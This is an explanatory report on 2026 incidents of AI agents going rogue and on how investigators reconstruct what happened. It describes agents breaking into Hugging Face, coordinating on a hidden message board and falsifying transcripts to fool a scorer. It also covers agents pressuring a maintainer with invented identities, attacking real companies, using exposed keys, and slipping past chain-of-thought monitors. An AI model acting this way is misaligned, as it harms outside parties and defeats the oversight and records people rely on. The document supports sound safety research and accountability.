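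Cotra's most important mistake was to think that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, which they already had a way to calculate. She and her colleagues looked for the real motive by using AI agents to classify the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The investigators had no time to check the classification carefully, so the figures are approximate.

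| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or systems that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both of the first two reasons. When the classifier had to choose one main reason for each agent, the main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

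OpenAI's technical report says instead that the agents looked for solutions online in order to cheat. The company's shorter summary is closer to Wijk and colleagues' account. It says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many continued the attack because of the check they imagined. An agent that can calculate the answer gains little by stealing it, so wanting to understand the scorer seems the better explanation for most of them. But records of other runs could have served either purpose, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

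This motive would have been very hard to forecast. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have expected the agents to submit their flags on the first night and stop. To do better, they would have had to foresee that the agents would read a paper about the test, draw a wrong conclusion about OpenAI's version, and act on that conclusion for days. This went beyond Vingean uncertainty, because even the result was in doubt, since agents that could have passed kept working instead.

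The agents' willingness to help one another also surprised Cotra. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. One agent with a large computing budget coordinated much of this work. While this agent was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. It had other agents recruit volunteers that had little of their budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent told it that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments traceable to this coordinator.

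The fifth surprise was how much effort agents put into changing their own transcripts. They inserted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

Cotra's mistakes are useful evidence about predictability because when she made her guesses, she already knew the outcome and roughly what kind of behaviour had led to it. She was still wrong about the scale, the motive and much of the method. A forecaster in June would have known even less. However, she wrote her list after learning the answers, and people sometimes misremember what they expected.

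### Overstepping when a solution exists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar experience later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools. It didn't expect them to act against real people, and it hadn't told them not to, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction.

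In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

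Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These figures can't reliably forecast a rate, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The agents had no connection with those that had attacked Hugging Face two weeks earlier, and most ran on a model from a company other than OpenAI, so cooperation between separate runs isn't limited to OpenAI's research model.

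The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the permitted scope. Laboratory tests of blocked agents suggest that violations would be more likely in those runs. AISI found that some agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. According to OpenAI, AISI also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions weren't necessary to complete the task.

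Agents can therefore behave this way even when their task is possible. The lack of an explicit limit may have contributed, as it did in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. But ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the intended flaw, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were exceeding their task. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was part of the test.

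### Noticing a problem without stopping it

After the July attack, OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe ones, staff should now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff noticed an alert within minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI responded far too slowly.

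By September, anyone who knew that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly got past internet restrictions since May could easily have predicted that another would do so, without knowing how. Because of the alert, nobody needed to have predicted the method. But a forecast and an early alert reduce the harm only if somebody acts on them, and in this case the agent had hours in which to do more.

### A question about a zoo entrance

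Tencent was using the agents on its cloud to evaluate other companies' models, and their task was much more ordinary. In a typical run, an agent had to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The information was on Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, but Amap blocked the agents' automated requests. Tencent said it hadn't intended what the agents did next.

The agents tried to reach the information through other public websites, and a few used access keys exposed in published code. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* counts 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* gives a lower total, more than 2,600, and describes the results of the first 2,372. Of those, nearly half ended at an empty map page or a login prompt, and almost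 a quarter at a blank tab. But one exposed key returned real data about places, and agents got some figures on zoo visitors from stored copies of Amap's pages.

Tencent didn't report this behaviour until outsiders had found it. Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers, traced the requests to Tencent's cloud and exchanged messages with the agents while they were running. According to Mint, the agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. An agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but nothing in the reported behaviour suggests a more complicated motive.

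This case had few of the features that made the July attack unusual. The question had nothing to do with security, and neither Tencent nor the researchers found signs that the agents were coordinating. Blocked access to Amap was enough to prompt the behaviour. TechRadar objects that Tencent, in using the word "unintended", avoids the awkward fact that the evaluation asked for data that only Amap displays. Someone who knew that Amap blocked automated requests could have predicted that persistent agents would look for a way round the block, though probably not which websites they would try.

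The consequences were also much smaller than in July, which is a reason to be careful with the word "rogue". Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, uses it for any agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. That definition covers both an agent that looks up a zoo entrance through an unusual website and one that breaks into a company's servers. Someone could correctly forecast that an agent will "go rogue" in this sense and still have almost no idea how much harm to expect.

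### Unforeseeable or merely unforeseen

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The same report shows that much of this had happened before. This suggests that the attack was foreseeable, but that nobody drew the right conclusion from the available evidence.

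| What agents did in July | Earlier cases at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Tried to reach the internet when stuck | 8 May (failed), 26 May (succeeded) |
| Left messages asking other agents for help | 12 May |
| Used exposed Hugging Face credentials | 13 May, 26 May |
| Took control of an internal service | 26 June |
| Attacked another company in a group of hundreds | None reported |
| Kept cheating for days after finding the answer | None reported |

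The cases in May also began with ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files the agent couldn't open. On 12 May, another agent needed a file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI hadn't meant to make either task impossible.

OpenAI worked out some of these events only afterwards, but its staff knew about others at the time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

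On 4 July, the agents' activity made the internal service fail. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They had fixed the flaw the agents had exploited, but the impossible tasks remained. A day later, agents found another way to leave messages.

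Someone who had combined these reports could have forecast that stuck agents would again communicate and try to get out, and could have given a good reason for it. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and ImpossibleBench had shown in 2025 that models cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI compared unsolved and solved tasks after the attack, but the scores it used already existed.

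The scale was harder to foresee, although simple arithmetic would have helped. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving the first message, the chance that at least one did so would be 98%, compared with 2% in a test of 100 agents. Once the first message exists, other agents can find it and reply, so their behaviour is no longer independent. A test of a single agent can't reveal this, because it includes no other agents to reply. A forecaster could reasonably have expected a message board to grow, but had no data for estimating whether 20 agents or 700 would join an attack.

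There was also some reason to expect cooperation. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. But nothing OpenAI has described from before July involved agents ruining their own tasks to benefit strangers, which is far more extreme than helping another agent find a file. The mistaken belief about the scorer had even less precedent, and without it the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

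All of these judgements may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. Suppose a company gets 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and two of them precede a serious incident. Each alert has a 1% chance of preceding an incident, but an investigator who looks back from the two incidents will find a warning both times. OpenAI's published timeline mostly lists events connected with the attack, so outsiders can't tell how many similar alerts weren't followed by an incident.

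Hindsight bias is a better excuse for the people on call than for the company. Even a 1% chance of a break-in could justify pausing an evaluation for a day. The responders in June had already identified the message board and what agents were using it for, so they had more than a vague sign of trouble. Their knowledge didn't reach the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later, and better forecasting wouldn't have solved that problem. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. Its summary says that with hindsight some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says "could have".

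OpenAI's claims about prevention need similar caution. It says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour in old records. A monitor adjusted after an incident should be good at recognising that incident but could be much worse at recognising an unfamiliar one.

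People who study these incidents disagree about how new the behaviour is. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls AISI's case an example of "genie behavior", his term for conduct like that in his hypothetical about the full flight. AISI calls the signs of deception novel and says it didn't anticipate how far the agents would go. Both can be right, because Schneier is classifying the kind of behaviour, while AISI was surprised mainly by its extent. Schneier's category would have been enough to justify limiting the agents' internet access in advance, but not to predict that an agent would invent several people to put pressure on a stranger.

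On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, which gave AISI a further reason to expect trouble four days before the behaviour in its runs began. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It now says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and should limit in advance what the model could do.

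Organisations can learn from one another's incidents only if they hear about them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes another case, in which OpenAI agents working on a web research test used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. This happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but became public only in September, when outside researchers discovered it. TNW points out that if OpenAI knew about the wikis in July, its investigators had a precedent to work from, but the company hasn't said publicly whether it knew. People outside OpenAI had no such precedent, so the cooperation in July was harder for them to foresee than it might have been for the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents.

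## Reconstructing an agent's method afterwards

Investigators took weeks to work out how agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had records of nearly everything the agents did. Nobody could have learned the method from a plan beforehand, because an agent usually chooses its method as it works, based on what it finds.

Anthropic describes two examples in its assessment of four incidents from its own security tests. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access to the real internet. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. It worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions, then came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. In another, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours.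 The agent began looking for it elsewhere and got into the systems of unrelated companies. When these runs began, even the agents couldn't have named the companies they would attack.

Someone who watches an agent work learns its method gradually. Suppose they can guess each next action correctly half the time. A method of 40 actions then carries 40 bits of surprise before the run, but only 10 bits once they have watched the first 30 actions. Someone who reviews every action before it takes effect doesn't have to guess. If nobody watches the run, the method can be known only afterwards.

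### Catching an action without explaining it

Detection during a run can stop an agent even if nobody foresaw its method, because a detector only has to pick up a sign that something is wrong, such as data leaving a system that should be closed. The alert at OpenAI on 20 September could have stopped an agent this way if the company had responded faster.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Separate monitors, which review the chain of thought afterwards, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to classify the incident as harming nobody. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the tests probably overstate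 how well the monitors would do with an unfamiliar one. METR also reports that its staff found new vulnerabilities when testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, later, OpenAI's.

Even a perfect alarm wouldn't show whether the agent did the same thing in earlier runs, whether other models would do it, or which change would prevent it. Reconstruction can also uncover incidents that no alarm caught. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching old transcripts, including one from January that wasn't discovered until August.

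That search shows how easily an incident can be missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the filter picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

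### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what it takes to reconstruct the behaviour of hundreds of agents. On 29 July, the investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
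7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and they ended that visit with about 280 transcripts and a full copy of the message board, which had arrived too late to study properly. On a second visit in early August, they started tracing messages to the agents that had written them and realised that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated this analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back for two more days and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these, so their total rose to about 1,300.

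The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries in the format agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. After putting the fragments together, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

To estimate how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of these other messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 is small, so on this evidence alone the first figure could be as low as about 95%.

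Tracing messages also corrected misunderstandings. The investigators had thought a word that appeared often on the board referred to a phase of a joint project. From the larger set of transcripts, they learned it was the name of an agent, usually the one that coordinated much of the work.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 of its transcript and 14:30 at entry 160, they would estimate that entry 120 happened at 14:10. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend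 to cluster, so the test reveals little about the method's accuracy over long stretches without any.

These times helped to establish who had influenced whom, since an agent can't copy an idea from a message that doesn't exist yet. But the times alone couldn't distinguish copying from independent invention. For example, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board about five hours after another had, but its chain of thought suggested that it had come up with the idea independently. Later, a different agent looked at an existing mailbox seven minutes after its creation and wrote that it would copy the convention.

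Many transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because an agent's working environment had reset and erased its recent activity. Some agents had also exchanged messages or files in places the copy of the board did not cover. The investigators could have missed falsified entries that were subtler than the tests they found in about 7% of the transcripts. METR has since argued that developers should protect their record-keeping tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

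### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the average were only a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 43 working years to finish all 1,300. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

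The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. For each portion of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote a report. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, so they often had to rely on the analysts' conclusions.

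The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine.

A consistent bias is harder to correct than occasional errors, because checking more cases with the same model reproduces it. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a harmful change in innocent terms, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

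Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They could not have covered this much material in six days without AI, but an obvious check would be to have a model from another developer repeat part of the work. Their broad findings, such as the existence of the message board and the aim of fooling the scorer, also rest on many messages they read themselves. Their counts of particular behaviours are less certain.

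### The terms of access and their critics

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They had no access to the research model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

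Critics objected to nearly all of these terms. Some thought the team was too small and the period too short, since it ended on 13 July and agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after that date. Others argued that a company shouldn't be able to call a report independent if it can redact the report and refuse future visits. They wanted something closer to an official plane crash investigation, in which the airline doesn't choose the questions.

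Wijk and colleagues partly confirm this concern. They write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing they considered important, apart from what they point out in the text. OpenAI also invited them back twice, and the extra data produced findings that embarrassed the company, such as the falsified transcripts. The criticism therefore seems stronger as an objection to what the investigation left out than as a reason to doubt its findings.

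METR had already argued for more thorough investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, the company would also retrain a model without part of its training data to test whether that part caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

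METR has an interest in companies commissioning more of these investigations because it carries them out. But its requests follow from the questions it wants to answer, since nobody can establish how training produced a behaviour from one week's transcripts. Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for a METR investigation of four incidents at Anthropic. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

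### Actions, stated reasons and causes

An investigator may want to know what an agent did, what reason it wrote down, or what caused its behaviour, and each requires different evidence. Records of tool calls, preferably checked against records from the systems the agent reached, establish what it did. The chain of thought contains the reason it wrote down. To identify a cause, the investigator usually has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes too.

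In its first account of its incidents, Anthropic did not distinguish between the reasons its models gave and the causes of their behaviour. In July, it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they regularly wrote in their chains of thought. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

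In one incident, the agent Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, without the events that preceded it. These copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly described its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but something about its situation during the run led it to interpret them differently.

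Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent had committed to its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250, although evidence that the systems were real kept building up. The model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

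Opus 4.7 changed its answers even more readily. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always admitted it had none. Its first answer may have been sincere, but it did not reliably predict what the model would conclude with more thought.

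The same caution applies to the agents' reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face, as counted by Wijk and colleagues, because those reasons come from what the agents wrote. They are still useful evidence, since the agents' actions fit the aim of understanding the scorer. But without the research model, the investigators could not test whether agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had known no scorer was reading their transcripts.

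### How far a chain of thought reflects the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer or action. One test is resampling, in which researchers cut a chain of thought at a chosen point, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the results. If deleting a sentence makes no difference to the decisions that follow, the sentence probably didn't cause the original decision.

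*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to find which sentences matter when a model solves a problem. It generated 100 continuations from points in correct and incorrect solutions by small reasoning models. The chance of a right answer rose or fell sharply at certain sentences, typically where the reasoning changed direction. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer, though some sentences affected it more than others.

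*Thought Branches* (2025) applied the idea to decisions that look like misbehaviour. Sentences in which a model expressed a wish to preserve itself had little effect on its decision, although a reader would probably have taken them for the motive. The study had to allow for a model restating a deleted idea a few sentences later, which would undo the deletion. It also found that information a model doesn't mention can still gradually influence its reasoning. For example, when models assessed job applicants, implicit clues to ethnicity and gender changed their reasoning.

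Anthropic's experiments extend this to much newer models and to real incidents. Its researchers edited the transcripts to add or strengthen particular evidence, then had the model continue.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company is real | 67% |
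| Opus 4.7 | A notice that forbids access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator that forbids access | 0% |

The signs of reality made Mythos 5 more likely to say, when it was about to commit to its plan, that the target might be real. It said so in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. If the belief that everything was simulated had been driving its behaviour, this much doubt should have made it go ahead less often. The belief did have some effect, however. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

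The reason Opus 4.7 gave was a better guide to its behaviour. It had written that the company was real but part of the exercise. As one would expect from that explanation, evidence that it lacked permission reduced its attacks, whereas evidence that the company was real did not. The other model's explanation was at best incomplete, so these results don't support a general rule that chains of thought are faithful or unfaithful.

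Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tools can produce descriptions that don't match anything in the model.

The transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face give some reason for optimism. Many of the agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but a search of the transcripts found no evidence that they tried to manipulate their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models haven't learned that anyone who scores them might read their reasoning. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes its reasoning as harder to monitor than Sol's.

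### Finding the step that mattered

A long run may contain thousands of steps, and the step that causes harm is often not the one that carries it out. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer service agent that pays a refund it should have denied. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, makes the payment and writes a polite confirmation. The payment does the damage, but the earlier decision to pay causes it. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step doesn't work well. Shah reports that the best accuracy on a standard test is about 14%.

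Shah's alternative is to return to a step, let the agent choose again, and run everything that follows. After many reruns, the investigator compares how often the bad outcome occurs. If the agent would wrongly decide to pay in 30% of cases and always acts on its decision, about 30% of the reruns that let it decide again will end in a wrong payment.

| Step from which the agent chooses again | Reruns with a wrong refund |
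|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% |
| Deciding to pay | 30% |
| Making the payment | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Rerunning the agent from the look-up seems to help as much as rerunning it from the decision to pay, but only because the agent then makes that decision again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, which here is the decision to pay.

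A different method is necessary when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the agent gets each step wrong 30% of the time when it redoes that step. If it redoes both steps, the failure occurs in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of reruns. If the investigator keeps one of the original mistakes and the agent redoes only the other step, the failure occurs in 30% of reruns, and if the investigator keeps both mistakes, it occurs in 100%. Keeping a mistake therefore raises the failure rate by 21 percentage points when the agent redoes the other step, and by 70 when the investigator keeps the other mistake too. The average, 45.5 points, is the mistake's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The two mistakes' Shapley values add up to 91 points, the difference between 9% and 100%.

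In a test with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points and gave almost nothing to a third step that had no influence. This confirms that the calculation works when the right answer is known. But Shah tested it only on small artificial examples, and his demonstrations used imitation tools that had no effect on real systems.

### Why a rerun differs from the original

Chance affects both the original run and its reruns, so a single transcript may not show what a model usually does. The transcript of Anthropic's research model ends with the agent recognising the name of a real company, declaring it out of scope and stopping its attack. But when Anthropic had the model continue from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The name did matter, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced it with a fictional one.

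It is unclear whether the model would have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in 43% of cases. If some reruns start in a way that makes the model unlikely ever to stop, the figure could be much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Reruns can miss a rare action, just as tests before release can, and long runs are slow to repeat. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so rerunning one of them in full 300 times would take at least 3,000 hours. Models on shared servers can also vary in their output even with deliberate randomness switched off. Shah found that a model running alone on a local computer with fixed random choices repeated itself exactly, but the most capable models rarely run that way.

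The original environment may also no longer exist. Websites change, companies close the accounts an agent used, and nobody should let an agent attack a real company again just to study its behaviour. Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the tools' replies, which may differ from what the real systems would have sent. In July's attack, an agent's environment included messages from hundreds of other agents. If the agent posted a slightly different message in a rerun, investigators would have to work out how all the other agents would have replied.

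A rerun that starts late in a transcript also inherits everything the agent has already done. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Its recent behaviour seems to have given it a reason to carry on. A late rerun may therefore explain why an agent continued, but not why it started.

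Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by building complete simulations of a similar test and running the models from the start. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of these runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The experiment can't show what they would do if they said the same of the real internet.

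None of these reruns shows what in training produced the behaviour. Anthropic searched its training data as far back as the Claude 4 models and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though more training on alignment reduced it.

Anthropic says researchers have more experience interpreting chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions than interpreting reruns, so in practice it trusts reruns less. But the claims it had to withdraw came from the chain of thought, which is a reason to doubt that ranking. One advantage of comparing edited and unedited reruns is that errors by the AI model grading them affect both groups. If the grader misses a fifth of the attacks in each group, both measured rates will be too low, but it will still be clear which is higher.

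### What the law requires companies to record

All these methods depend on records, and current law requires few of the records that investigators used in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Its logging duties for these systems don't apply yet. When they do, Article 12 will require the systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 will require the providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

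Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, and sooner in the gravest cases. Providers must also investigate, and until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model or system goes on the market, and agents in such tests caused several of the incidents of 2026.

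California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

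Neither law explicitly requires a developer to keep complete transcripts of the agents it tests internally that include the chain of thought and a timestamp for every action. Nor does either require the developer to keep the model available so that somebody can run it again.
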